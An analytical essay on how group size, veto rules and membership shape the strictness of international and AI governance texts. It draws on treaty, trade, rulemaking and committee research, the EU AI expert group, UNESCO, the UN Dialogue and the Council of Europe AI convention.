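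Changing the voting rule can have a large effect. In the late 1980s, the European Community's negotiations on catalytic converters stalled over small cars while every government had a veto. The Community was able to agree on an ambitious target after it moved to majority voting, although Hovi and Sprinz note that other factors contributed.

A government with a veto may also decide not to use it. The United Kingdom was the most reluctant member in the Community's talks on pollution from large power plants, which also required unanimity. Other governments compensated its former allies until it stood alone, and it then made concessions. The political damage of being the only one to refuse can raise a member's limit, which the formula treats as fixed.

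### Paying for consent

The British case also undermines the third premise, since some of the governments involved received something in return. A reluctant country might lose $3 million a year under a stricter rule, while four others each gain $1 million. If each of the four pays it $800,000 a year, all five come out $200,000 ahead. The stricter rule can then pass unanimously.

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, review eight case studies of how states design international institutions. They had expected states to restrict membership where rules were hard to enforce, to keep out those who would not cooperate. All three studies that tested this contradicted it, two of them with qualifications. One reason is that the uncooperative party is often the source of the problem. If German factories dump chemicals in a river and the Dutch suffer downstream, an agreement without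 Germany achieves nothing, so the Dutch may do better to pay the polluter to stop.

Some proposals would make AI rules stricter by inviting only willing countries. Leaving out the most reluctant government would remove an obstacle, but also most of the benefit if that country is home to a leading developer. Inducements to join need not be financial. Companies can use the EU code to show compliance with the AI Act, which gives them a reason to accept duties they might otherwise refuse.

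### Different duties for different members

The fourth premise has drawn the most thorough criticism. Political scientists often describe a breadth-depth trade-off, in which an agreement demands less of each party as more parties join. Gilligan, in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), attributes this conclusion to the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy.

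A model by the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom relies on that assumption. In Gilligan's version, eleven states, numbered from 1, which wants the least pollution, to 11, which wants the most, share a body of water and vote on one limit for everybody. If all eleven take part, the limit preferred by the median state, state 6, wins. If only states 1 to 5 form a club, the median is state 3, and its stricter limit wins.

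The club is stricter because of which states it admits, not because it has fewer members. The median of five states drawn at random from the eleven would on average be state 6, the same as for the full group. Real small coalitions are usually coalitions of the willing, so their successes are weak evidence that small size itself helps.

Gilligan then drops the assumption and lets each state have its own limit. Each state has a preferred level for its own pollution and wants every other state to emit nothing. One state proposes a treaty that names the members and sets a limit for each. If any invited state refuses, there is no treaty in that round and bargaining continues. If a member later cheats, the others go back to polluting freely for a period.

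In the worked example, four states would each emit 1 unit if left alone, and a fifth, the laggard, would emit 2. The table compares a treaty that includes the laggard with one that leaves it out.

| | No treaty | All five join | Laggard left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that proposes the treaty | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the other three | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Laggard | 2.00 | 1.34 | 2.00 |
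| Total pollution | 6.00 | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Leaving out the laggard raises total pollution by more than half, partly because three of the remaining members then cut their own pollution less. These three states value the laggard's cut and are willing to cut deeply in exchange for it. The trade-off between broad membership and deep cuts has therefore disappeared, and these three states cut more when the laggard is included.

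The result depends on the strong assumption that one state's refusal would stop everyone. The laggard joins only for this reason, since it would be better off outside the treaty, where it could benefit from the others' cuts without making its own. Gilligan acknowledges that real treaties usually take effect without every relevant state. The model is also a poor guide where the members need one common policy, as in a currency union.

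AI texts can set different duties, as the EU AI Act does for the most capable models, and a treaty could do the same for countries with large developers. This may help less than it does with pollution, depending on the risk. Pollution adds up, so even a small cut by a reluctant country helps everyone. But if the main danger is that one careless developer releases a model that helps someone build a weapon, strict duties for careful developers will not make up for a lenient duty on the careless one. That makes the case for a uniform minimum much stronger, but it also gives the least willing member much more influence over the text.

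### Evidence from 211 environmental treaties

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), tested the trade-off on 211 environmental treaties and protocols, all open to every country. They recorded whether each text had features such as a numerical target or a monitoring procedure. They estimated how each feature related to the number of countries that had ratified the text by 2006, allowing for the subject matter and how long the treaty had been open.

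| Feature of the treaty | Coefficient (standard error) | Change in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, quantified obligations | −0.356 (0.160) | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | 0.056 (0.154) | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | 0.058 (0.157) | +6% | No |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 0.254 (0.125) | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance for any member | 0.583 (0.199) | +79% | Yes |
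| Assistance for developing countries | 2.012 (0.246) | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −0.421 (0.200) | −34% | Yes |

The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale. Raising *e* to the power −0.356 gives 0.70, so a treaty that would otherwise have had 100 ratifications would have about 70 if it contained a numerical target.

Precision appears to deter governments from joining a treaty, while delegation does not. This is encouraging for anyone who wants outside checks in an AI agreement, but Bernauer and colleagues concede that many of the monitoring and enforcement clauses may have little force. Governments would have no reason to avoid a treaty over an inspection procedure they never expect to face.

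The figure for developing countries can't be a literal forecast, because it would raise a treaty from 30 ratifications to 224, more than the number of countries in the world. Negotiators who need nearly every country to join are also more likely to offer assistance, so some of the apparent effect may come from the need for wide membership leading to assistance. Still, the direction of the effect fits the argument about paying for consent. The Montreal Protocol combined specific targets, enforcement and a fund for poorer countries, and 164 countries had ratified it by 2006.

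The larger problem is that the study includes only treaties that reached a written text. If governments had already watered down a treaty to please the least willing among them, it appears in the data as a vague treaty with many members. If the talks collapsed, it does not appear at all. Bernauer and colleagues could not control for how many countries took part in the negotiations, and they expect that this leads them to underestimate how much specific obligations deter countries.

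### Evidence from world trade

Trade provides a longer example of an agreement growing. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began in the 1940s, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) succeeded it in 1995. According to Bagwell, Bown and Staiger (2016), membership rose from 23 to 161 economies while eight rounds of negotiations brought the average tariff on industrial goods below 4 per cent. The agreement thus became both broader and more demanding for about half a century, which a simple trade-off between breadth and strength would not predict. The ninth round, the Doha Round, then stalled.

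*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) argues that growth nevertheless made both institutions less effective, because consensus let any member hold up new rules. Under the GATT, even a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it.

The test uses a gravity model, which estimates how much two countries would normally trade and then checks whether pairs that belong to the same institution trade more. In the main version, with 681,086 observations from 1948 to 2012, joint membership of the GATT was associated with roughly 20 per cent more imports when it had ten members. The effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after about 60 members, a size the GATT reached around 1964. For the WTO, the effect was nearly 50 per cent at 98 members in 1995 and was no longer statistically significant by about 148 members in 2005.

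The finding for the GATT is not robust. Using a stricter statistical method and over a million observations, Bearce and colleagues found no detectable benefit from the GATT at any size, and so no decline in benefit as membership grew. The WTO result held, with a significant effect only while membership was below about 125.

Even the WTO result measures how much countries traded, and trade can fall while the text gets stricter. Bearce and colleagues acknowledge that successive rounds deepened the formal commitments. Members could respond to tariff limits by protecting their industries in ways the rules did not cover, and the consensus rule made these gaps hard to close.

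Who used the veto also matters. The WTO's appeals body needs three judges to hear a case, and by December 2019 it had only one because the United States had repeatedly blocked appointments. One powerful member with a veto could have done the same in a group of ten. By contrast, the talks that created the WTO succeeded with around a hundred participants, partly because the United States and the European Community used their economic power to conclude them.

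### Weak duties for many, or strong duties for few

Some theory is more pessimistic than either set of evidence. Harstad and Kessler (2024) explain in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* that standard models predict a deep and binding environmental treaty will have no more than three members, since other countries can free-ride. Real treaties are often far larger. Harstad and Kessler suggest that governments also join to bind their successors, who will be tempted to put off costly action. In their model, for any deep and narrow treaty there is a shallower, broader one that every country prefers.

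An agreement that requires little of each member can therefore still have a large total effect. If three countries each cut pollution by 10 units, the total is 30, but if 50 countries each cut it by 1 unit, the total is 50. This argument applies only when each member has a real duty, however modest, so it does not defend a principle that requires nothing, even one adopted by 193 states.

Most of this research examines how the depth of an agreement affects who joins, or how membership affects cooperation afterwards. It does not measure whether adding drafters or commenters makes a text vaguer. The evidence from treaties and trade is only an indirect guide to AI documents, and applying the formula to them requires choosing the right people to count.

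### Whom the formula counts

Expected strictness is 1/(*n*+1), where *n* is the number of people, states or companies whose refusal would stop the text. Commenters without a veto don't count towards *n*. They may persuade the drafters or embarrass a reluctant member into accepting more, but they can't force the text down to their own limit. A process with five veto holders has an expected strictness of 0.17, with or without 1,000 commenters. If each of the 1,000 could also block the text, the figure would be 0.001.

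Firms that may refuse to sign belong in the calculation, but a firm that refuses, as Meta did with the EU code, usually exempts only itself. Drafters can therefore seek every signature or write a stricter text that fewer firms will sign. Suppose there are ten developers, and the strictest text each will accept is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the drafters insist on all ten signatures, the expected strictness is 1/11, or about 0.09, which totals about 0.9 across the ten signatories. If they instead write a text of strictness 0.5, about five developers sign and the total is about 2.5.

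More generally, a text of strictness *s* keeps a share 1−*s* of the developers, so the total (strictness times the number of signatories) is proportional to *s*(1−*s*). This is highest at *s* = 0.5, however many developers there are. A right to stay out therefore weakens a text much less than a right to block, provided the drafters are willing to lose some signatures. If they or the politicians they answer to treat a missing signature as a failure, every firm regains something close to a full veto. The total may also be misleading, because the developers who stay out could be the ones whose models pose the greatest risk.

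What a firm will accept also depends on what happens if it refuses. Hovi and Sprinz point out that Underdal's law assumes each state goes its own way without an agreement, whereas in practice an existing arrangement often continues. Suppose a law already imposes duties of strictness 0.4 on every firm, and no firm gains by refusing a text at that level. The firms' limits then run from 0.4 to 1, and the expected result under unanimity is 0.4 + 0.6/(*n*+1), which is 0.5 for five firms and still just above 0.4 for a thousand. Because the AI Act binds non-signatories too, a developer gains less by refusing the EU code than by refusing a pledge that no law backs.

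## How group size affects the work of drafting

In the formula above, a thousand commenters who cannot block a text do not lower its expected strictness. They could still change the text by making drafting slower, more careless or better informed. Precise rules are probably affected most, since they take more work to write than general principles.

### Talking time

A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n*−1)/2 pairs. The table shows the number of pairs among the 13 experts who wrote the final EU code, the 52 members of the EU's 2019 expert group on AI ethics, and a forum of 1,000.

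| People | Pairs | Speaking time each in a two-hour meeting | Links if everyone deals only with a chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 78 | 9.2 minutes | 12 |
| 52 | 1,326 | 2.3 minutes | 51 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 7.2 seconds | 999 |

The number of pairs of participants matters if everyone has to reconcile their wording with everyone else's, which few large bodies require. If participants send comments to a chair instead, the number of links grows only in proportion to the number of participants, and the main limit is how much the drafters can read.

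That limit can still be severe. At one minute each, the 50,000 comments from UNESCO's consultation on AI ethics would take 833 hours to read, or about 35 hours for each of the 24 experts if they divided the comments equally. At ten minutes each, which is a short time to consider a proposal to change a legal definition, every expert would need almost nine working weeks. Drafters with that much to read may be tempted to use general wording, since they can answer dozens of conflicting comments with one vague phrase.

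### Leaving the work to others

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a large group often leave a shared task undone even when all of them want it done. Suppose that fixing a badly worded clause is worth $1 million, split equally among the group's members, and that preparing a good proposal costs $5,000. In a group of 13, each member gains about $77,000 from the fix, so any one of them would come out ahead even after paying for the whole proposal. In a group of 1,000, each member gains $1,000, which is less than the proposal costs, so nobody has a reason to pay for it alone.

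Olson's argument depends on how the benefits are divided. If one company stands to gain $200,000 from the change, it will pay for the proposal even if many others benefit for free. The few participants with the most at stake, who in AI are usually the developers, may therefore contribute the most to a large consultation. Whether this weakens the text depends on what they want, but a company facing a new duty will often want it loosened.

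UNESCO received 50,000 comments, so members of large groups don't always stay silent. Many people who answer consultations are paid to do so, and a short comment takes little effort. Olson's argument applies more to contributions that take a lot of work, such as a tested measurement method or a complete alternative draft.

The French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann measured a related effect in rope-pulling experiments published in 1913. Two people pulled with 93 per cent of their combined individual strength, three with 85 per cent and eight with 49 per cent. Some of that loss could come from people pulling at different moments rather than pulling less hard.

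Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) separated the two causes in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*. They asked students to clap and shout as loudly as they could. Pairs produced 71 per cent of their combined solo capacity, groups of four 51 per cent and groups of six 40 per cent. In a second experiment, the students wore blindfolds and headphones, and some shouted alone while believing that others were shouting too. Those students reached 82 per cent of their solo level when they thought they had one companion and 74 per cent when they thought they had five. Real groups of six reached 36 per cent, so less than half of the loss came from reduced effort, which the researchers called *social loafing*.

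Even so, the larger groups were louder overall. Six people at 40 per cent of capacity make as much noise as 2.4 people shouting alone, compared with 1.4 for a pair. Shouting is also a poor model of drafting, because nobody in the group can tell who is slacking. When Williams, Harkins and Latané (1981) let participants believe that the experimenters could identify each person's noise, the loafing disappeared. This suggests that a named expert responsible for one chapter would loaf less than an anonymous member of a plenary, and that a large body could reduce loafing by assigning specific clauses to specific people.

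### Cabinets of more than twenty

The belief that committees fail above a certain size owes a good deal to C. Northcote Parkinson, a British historian who wrote about it half in jest in the 1950s. According to Klimek, Hanel and Thurner (2008), in *Parkinson's Law Quantified*, Parkinson followed England's highest executive council from 1257 to 1955 and found the same cycle five times. A small council grew to more than 20 members, and a new one soon replaced it. (Parkinson's better-known law, that work expands to use up the resources available, is about the growth of office staff.)

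*To how many politicians should government be left?* (2008), by the same three researchers, tested the idea on the cabinets of 197 countries and territories. The cabinets ranged from five members in Liechtenstein and Monaco to 54 in Sri Lanka, and most had between 13 and 20. Countries with larger cabinets tended to score worse on four measures. The correlation with cabinet size was −0.88 for both human development and political stability, −0.82 for citizens' voice in government and −0.73 for government effectiveness. On each measure, the average score fell below the world average when cabinets reached about 20 members.

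These correlations look stronger than the underlying pattern because Klimek and colleagues first averaged all the countries with the same cabinet size. That leaves at most 34 data points and hides the differences among the countries averaged together, such as Canada and Somalia, which both had 32 ministers.

Bad government could also lead to large cabinets, rather than the reverse. Klimek and colleagues suggest that where a ruler holds the real power, a cabinet seat matters less and more people get one. Countries in Africa and Asia tended to have both larger cabinets and lower scores, so a history of poverty or conflict might explain both. Klimek and colleagues checked that a country's area and population did not explain the result, but other explanations are more plausible than those two.

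They also built a model of how opinions spread in a group. Each member holds one of two views, listens to eight others, and switches only if more than 60 per cent of those eight disagree. In groups of fewer than ten, everyone hears everyone else and the group always reaches agreement, except when it has eight members. In larger groups, factions can form. Five members who share a view and listen to one another can hold out indefinitely, because each hears at most four opponents out of eight, or 50 per cent.

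In groups of 10 to about 20 members, each newcomer raises the chance of a lasting split by 1.3 percentage points. Beyond about 20, each adds only 0.65 points. The threshold is where an extra member starts to do less additional harm, not where a group stops functioning. Klimek and colleagues infer that groups resist newcomers below the threshold but have little reason to refuse them above it, so larger groups keep growing. The figure of 20 is based on each member listening to eight others, and it shifts if they listen to six.

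The model counts any remaining disagreement as failure. A committee of 20 that split 15 to 5 would fail by this measure, although it would reach a decision under majority rule. Much of the apparent effect of size therefore comes from the difficulty of getting everyone to agree, which is the veto problem. Cabinets also spend most of their time running a government, and a country's life expectancy is very weak evidence of how well its ministers would draft a testing requirement.

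### When more people help

Larger groups also know more. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved what is now called the *jury theorem*, for votes on a question with a right and a wrong answer. If each member is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

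Suppose three experts vote on whether a proposed test would detect a dangerous ability in an AI model, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. The figure rises to 77 per cent with 13 experts and 98 per cent with 101. If each expert had only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority of a large group would almost certainly be wrong.

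The independence assumption is hard to satisfy because experts read the same papers, and many have worked for the same few companies. Suppose an expert is still right 60 per cent of the time on average, but 70 per cent of the time on six questions out of ten and 45 per cent on the other four, where slightly more than half of the profession shares a misconception.

| Group size | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared misconception on 40% of questions |
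|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 13 | 77% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 66% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 60% |

A group of 1,001 experts gets nearly all the easier questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it does no better than a single expert. A group of 13 does best of the four sizes because it sometimes happens to have a majority who avoided the misconception. Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision Accuracy in Complex Environments Is Often Maximized by Small Group Sizes*, reached a similar conclusion with models in which members rely partly on the same information. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2018) found that moderately sized groups can outperform both individuals and large crowds on a mix of easy and hard questions.

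Drafters need to find mistakes as well as vote on answers. One reader who notices a loophole is enough if the drafters can confirm that it exists. If each reader has a 1 per cent chance of spotting it, 13 readers have a 12 per cent chance of finding it between them, and 1,000 readers are almost certain to find it. This is a much better argument for consulting widely than the jury theorem, and the 1,000 readers don't have to draft or vote on anything, although the drafters need enough time to recognise the one useful comment.

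### Committees of 25

The closest field evidence comes from *negotiated rulemaking* in the United States. A federal agency normally drafts a rule itself, publishes it for comment and then issues a final version. In negotiated rulemaking, a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and agency staff first tries to agree on the draft. The agency usually proposes the draft the committee agreed on, though it does not have to, and then takes comments as usual.

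The U.S. Code's *Negotiated Rulemaking Procedure* limits negotiated rulemaking committees to 25 members unless the head of the agency decides that more are needed for the committee to function or for balanced membership. It also defines consensus as unanimous concurrence, so any member can veto an agreement unless the committee chooses another definition.

Supporters of negotiated rulemaking promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, tested both claims on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had used the procedure more than any other agency. To judge speed, he used comparison figures from an earlier study of 150 of the agency's more substantial rules.

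| | Negotiated EPA rules | Other EPA rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 1,013 days (12 rules) | 1,108 days |
| Average if three unfinished rules had ended in December 1996 | 1,129 days | — |
| Median time | 777 days (12 rules) | 872 days |
| Challenged in court | 6 of 12 (50%) | 26% of all rules; 35% of significant rules under two major laws |

The earlier study reported that negotiation saved 11 months, but it included only four negotiated rules. With all 12, the average saving was about three months, and Coglianese thinks even this may come from timing the negotiated rules from a later stage. Including the three unfinished rules would eliminate the saving.

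The litigation figures don't establish that negotiation increases lawsuits. If negotiated rules had the same 35 per cent chance of a challenge as other significant rules, six or more out of 12 would still be challenged about 21 per cent of the time. The figures also don't support the promise that negotiation nearly eliminates lawsuits.

Some of the challenges came from groups without seats on the committees. One EPA rule on cleaner petrol made transport companies liable if the fuel they carried failed to meet the standard. Their trade association, which represented about 200 companies and had no seat on the committee, sued. Three chemical industry associations without seats challenged a list of suspect chemicals in a rule on furniture coatings. More seats might have prevented some challenges but not all, because the American Petroleum Institute had a seat on the petrol committee and still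 sued.

Philip Harter, the lawyer who had developed the procedure in the 1980s, disputed Coglianese's methods and conclusions. Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, report Harter's argument that speed and less litigation were not the only goals, and that negotiated rules tend to be better informed, stricter and cheaper to carry out. They also describe interviews in which Langbein and Kerwin found that participants in EPA negotiations were more satisfied than participants in ordinary rulemaking and learned more from one another. The negotiators also spent nearly twice as much relative to their resources.

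Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, called Coglianese's comparison narrow because it covered only time and litigation, and noted that its method was controversial. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, replied that Harter had offered no credible evidence that the negotiated rules were better. Neither side's data settle whether negotiation produces more demanding obligations. Satisfaction is weak evidence of quality because a committee could be happy with a lenient rule, and the time it took to finish a rule doesn't measure its strictness.

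Another dispute is over which rules agencies chose to negotiate. If they chose the hardest ones, an average result would be a success. Coglianese argues that the EPA chose rules of secondary importance that affected a limited number of parties, as its guidelines recommended. About 33 per cent of the negotiated rules counted as "major", compared with 29 per cent in the comparison group.

The main weakness of Coglianese's figures as evidence about group size is that they compare two procedures, not small committees with large ones. Any number of people can comment in ordinary rulemaking too. Negotiation adds a group of interested parties who write the draft together and must normally all accept it. The lack of a clear gain in speed is therefore evidence about joint drafting by parties, many of whom hold vetoes, and only indirectly about drafting in a group of 25.

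Schuck and Kochevar conclude that negotiation works best with an easily identified, moderately sized group whose interests are well defined and in conflict. Their example of failure is the negotiations over American school standards, where Congress wanted representatives of migrant children, homeless children, test publishers, private schools and many others. Four non-profit groups and a parent sued over the composition of one of the committees. Schuck and Kochevar argue that adding parties raises costs and makes useful bargains less likely, while excluding them invites complaints. Their argument is plausible, but it rests on a few cases rather than on measurement, and school standards were contentious enough to cause trouble for a committee of any size.

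Agencies have become less keen on negotiating committees. They set up about seven a year in the 1990s but about 2.4 a year between late 2007 and early 2013, and a statute required 11 of the last 13.

### Committees inside large organisations

Large organisations can avoid some of these costs by giving the drafting to a committee, which is a very common practice. Kennard (2017), in *The Politics of Expertise*, counts 29 subsidiary committees of the UN General Assembly, and the World Trade Organization's 28 permanent committees and subcommittees held an average of 19 meetings a month in 2016.

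Giesen, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Specialized Committees of International Organizations an Important Source of Organizational Autonomy*, explain why specialized committees can shape a decision even though a higher body has the final say. A committee with one narrow task attracts specialists, because a state that sends a generalist will have less influence over the discussion. Specialists share professional standards that rule out some proposals as unworkable, so the committee tends to agree on something technically sound. The higher body must then either accept a finished text or start a long negotiation in which any gain for one side is usually a loss for another, so it often accepts the text. If the committee cannot settle a few clauses, it puts them in brackets, and the higher body argues only about those.

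This effect comes from the committee's narrow task and the kind of people who attend, and does not depend on the committee being small. In the basic version of the theory, every member state has a seat on the committee, which decides by consensus, as the higher body might. A committee of 193 technical specialists could have advantages that a small group of ministers with a broad agenda would lack, though the committee would still face the limits on talking time.

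Giesen and colleagues examined 20 organisations that deal with financial regulation or the environment, and found that their committees generally met the conditions for this kind of influence. They traced the influence itself in one case, a decision under the convention that protects the North-East Atlantic from pollution. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the conditions are widespread than that committees usually change the outcome.

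UNESCO's talks on AI ethics fit the theory fairly well, since the plenary approved most of the paragraphs that the experts' meetings had prepared. But Giesen and colleagues expect the higher body to reopen a text when the committee was divided or the proposal would heavily burden particular members. So a committee's exact wording is more likely to survive if it describes a test procedure that every government finds acceptable than if it creates a duty that falls mainly on companies in one or two countries.

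## Advisory groups and international forums: principles, declarations and a treaty

In 2018 the European Commission set up a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked it for a set of ethics guidelines and a set of policy and investment recommendations. People often cite the group as an example of a big committee weakening a text, largely because one member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, publicly described how it happened.

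### The expert group's red lines

Metzinger (2019), in *AI at the service of society*, divides the members into 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, count 26 members, half the group, as industry because they include people from lobbying associations.

Metzinger says he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and systems that conceal that they are AI. Industry representatives then pressed the group to drop the term. The guidelines of April 2019 contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and treat such uses as "concerns".

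Ursula Pachl, who represented a European consumer organisation, told Klöver and Fanta a similar story and said the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope had secured the change. The head declined to comment, so industry's side is missing. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shares Metzinger's disappointment, but he isn't an independent witness because he had helped Metzinger write passages that the group left out.

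The 26 industry members held half the seats, so they could only have tied a vote, even if they all voted together. But the timetable in Metzinger's slides gives "consensus in principle" as the aim for each chapter, so supporters of the red lines needed their opponents to at least acquiesce. Under that rule, industry might have had much the same power with a quarter of the seats.

The group's other large deletion, which industry's influence does not explain, was a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems becoming so intelligent that they escape human control. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. The group cut it to a footnote, in which it recorded that some members saw such risks and many others thought them unrealistic. A committee of ten that included Dignum and Floridi would have faced the same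 threat, but a larger committee is more likely to include someone willing to make one.

The guidelines are not binding, but Klöver and Fanta found them "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier codes, for example in recommending an assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights before its development. In an article excerpted on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the result a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text on the subject in the world.

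### Principles from the OECD and UNESCO

The OECD's AI principles followed in May 2019. More than 50 experts worked on the first version, about as many as in the EU group. Government officials then negotiated the text, and any member state could have blocked it. Under the principles, "AI actors" "should" respect human rights, be transparent and answer for how their systems work. The text gets one of the six possible points because it names an addressee. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, counts 48 states and the EU as adherents, slightly more than Natorski's 47.

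UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, adopted by 193 states, gets about the same score, but it includes the red line that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The EU's group of 52 experts had removed this red line because they could not agree on it.

UNESCO, the larger body, wrote the more specific prohibition, though the comparison isn't entirely fair. Companies had no vote at UNESCO, and no single state could block the text. The EU's experts knew that the Commission was considering legislation, which gave companies more reason to fight over each phrase. Governments that already practised mass surveillance could accept UNESCO's sentence because they would face no penalty for continuing.

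### Forums that nobody asked to write rules

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). It produced no commitments, which seems to strongly support the claim that large bodies can't write rules.

The General Assembly had not asked the Dialogue to write rules. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes it as a platform where governments and others discuss cooperation, share best practices and hold open discussions. A much smaller group with the same instructions would also have produced no rules.

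The participants might have struggled to agree on rules anyway. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law, while the statements from Japan, Türkiye and a large bloc of developing countries did not mention human rights. The *EJIL: Talk!* article infers that a global approach based on human rights divides governments, and that commitments on access to AI technology are more likely. However, leaving human rights out of a short speech is weak evidence of opposition, and Japan had signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights the year before.

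The UN's scientific panel on AI has only 40 members, a manageable size for a drafting committee. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, over American opposition, so on that occasion a single powerful state could not block the UN. But the panel's job is to assess evidence, and under its mandate its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Neither the Dialogue nor the panel is therefore evidence of whether a UN body of its size could write firm rules. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

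### A call from twenty leaders

Smaller groups of governments can be vague as well. On 21 September 2026 the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Leaders of more than 20 countries joined it, including Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia and South Africa, as did the president of the European Commission. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, they asked for more transparency from companies, safety tests before deployment, independent evaluations and closer international cooperation. They also proposed examining whether to create an international oversight mechanism, which could define common standards and help countries share information about incidents.

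About 20 willing governments took part, which is the number Naím recommended for negotiations, but the result is still a statement of aims. Its central demand is that AI must remain under human direction and control. "Must" is firm wording, but it applies to AI, so the demand places no duty on any government or company.

But the two governments with the most influence over AI, the United States and China, did not sign. France, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and South Korea were also missing from the first list of signatories, although *Le Monde Informatique* points out that not signing differs from opposing the idea. In November, France hosted a separate declaration that companies also signed.

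The leaders who did sign could have promised to require tests in their own countries. They didn't need America's consent for that, and a company that wants to sell in Germany or Canada has to obey the laws there. Neither a large membership nor a reluctant government's veto therefore explains their caution. A joint statement that heads of government release alongside a UN meeting is poorly suited to setting detailed duties.

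### How the Council of Europe negotiated a treaty

The Council of Europe, unlike the UN Dialogue, set out to write law. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* quotes the negotiating committee's instructions to "elaborate an appropriate legal framework". The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had asked for a binding text that would be "addressed to all stakeholders" and include ways to ensure that states carried it out. In a 2021 consultation with 260 responses, most participants supported a binding treaty but differed over companies and enforcement.

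All 46 member states had a vote in the committee, but Hoxtell, who interviewed people involved, found that it was dominated by the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU's 27 members, and the United States, which had no vote. Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave them a mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiation began in spring 2023 and ended in March 2024.

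The main dispute was over private companies. The EU wanted the treaty to cover them unless a state opted out, and the United States wanted it to cover them only if a state opted in. Congress had passed no law letting the Biden administration bind companies this way, so American negotiators insisted they could sign only an opt-in version. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed them, and they won. The United States could not formally block the treaty, but other governments wanted its signature so badly that it had a veto in practice.

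The positions were reversed on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security uses of AI, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits on those uses. EU governments had insisted on keeping such uses out of the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include them in the treaty. This time the EU won, and the treaty exempts national security uses.

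The least willing party therefore changed with the subject. The formula in the earlier section puts every member on a single scale of strictness, but a negotiation usually covers several subjects, and each can have a different holdout. Here the text lost its firm rules on companies because of one power and its coverage of national security because of the other. Those two powers would probably have agreed on much the same text without the dozens of other governments in the room.

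Many of those governments preferred a loose text anyway. Hoxtell lists Germany, France, Spain and five other EU members that put wide membership ahead of strict duties. The AI Act would bind companies in their countries whatever the treaty required, so they lost little by accepting a weak treaty, which might attract countries with no AI law.

The committee also had 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry. Governments kept them out of the drafting group, saying this would speed up the work and prevent leaks. The representatives could comment on drafts but had little time to do so. According to Hoxtell, those from companies said little because they saw early on that the treaty would create no new direct duties for them. Campaign groups wanted bans, independent oversight and full coverage of companies, so the exclusion mostly removed people who wanted a stricter text. The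 campaigners still won some points, including a requirement to assess effects on human rights.

### What changed between the drafts

Readers can compare the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) with the final text, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius.

| Subject | Draft of July 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | No distinction between companies and public bodies | Each state either applies the treaty's principles to companies or takes "other appropriate measures" |
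| Bans and moratoriums | States must put mechanisms for them in place | States must assess whether they are needed |
| Dealing with a machine | People have a right to know, unless it is obvious | States "shall seek to ensure" that people are told, "as appropriate for the context" |
| Safety | States must ensure adequate safety and security requirements | States take measures, "as appropriate", to promote reliability |
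| Complaints | No separate provision | People must have an effective way to complain to the authorities |
| Reporting | No separate duty | Each state reports within two years of joining, and periodically after that |

The first four changes weakened the text and the last two strengthened it. States softened the clauses on what they must achieve but accepted more procedural requirements. This fits the evidence from environmental treaties, where numerical targets deterred governments from joining but monitoring clauses did not.

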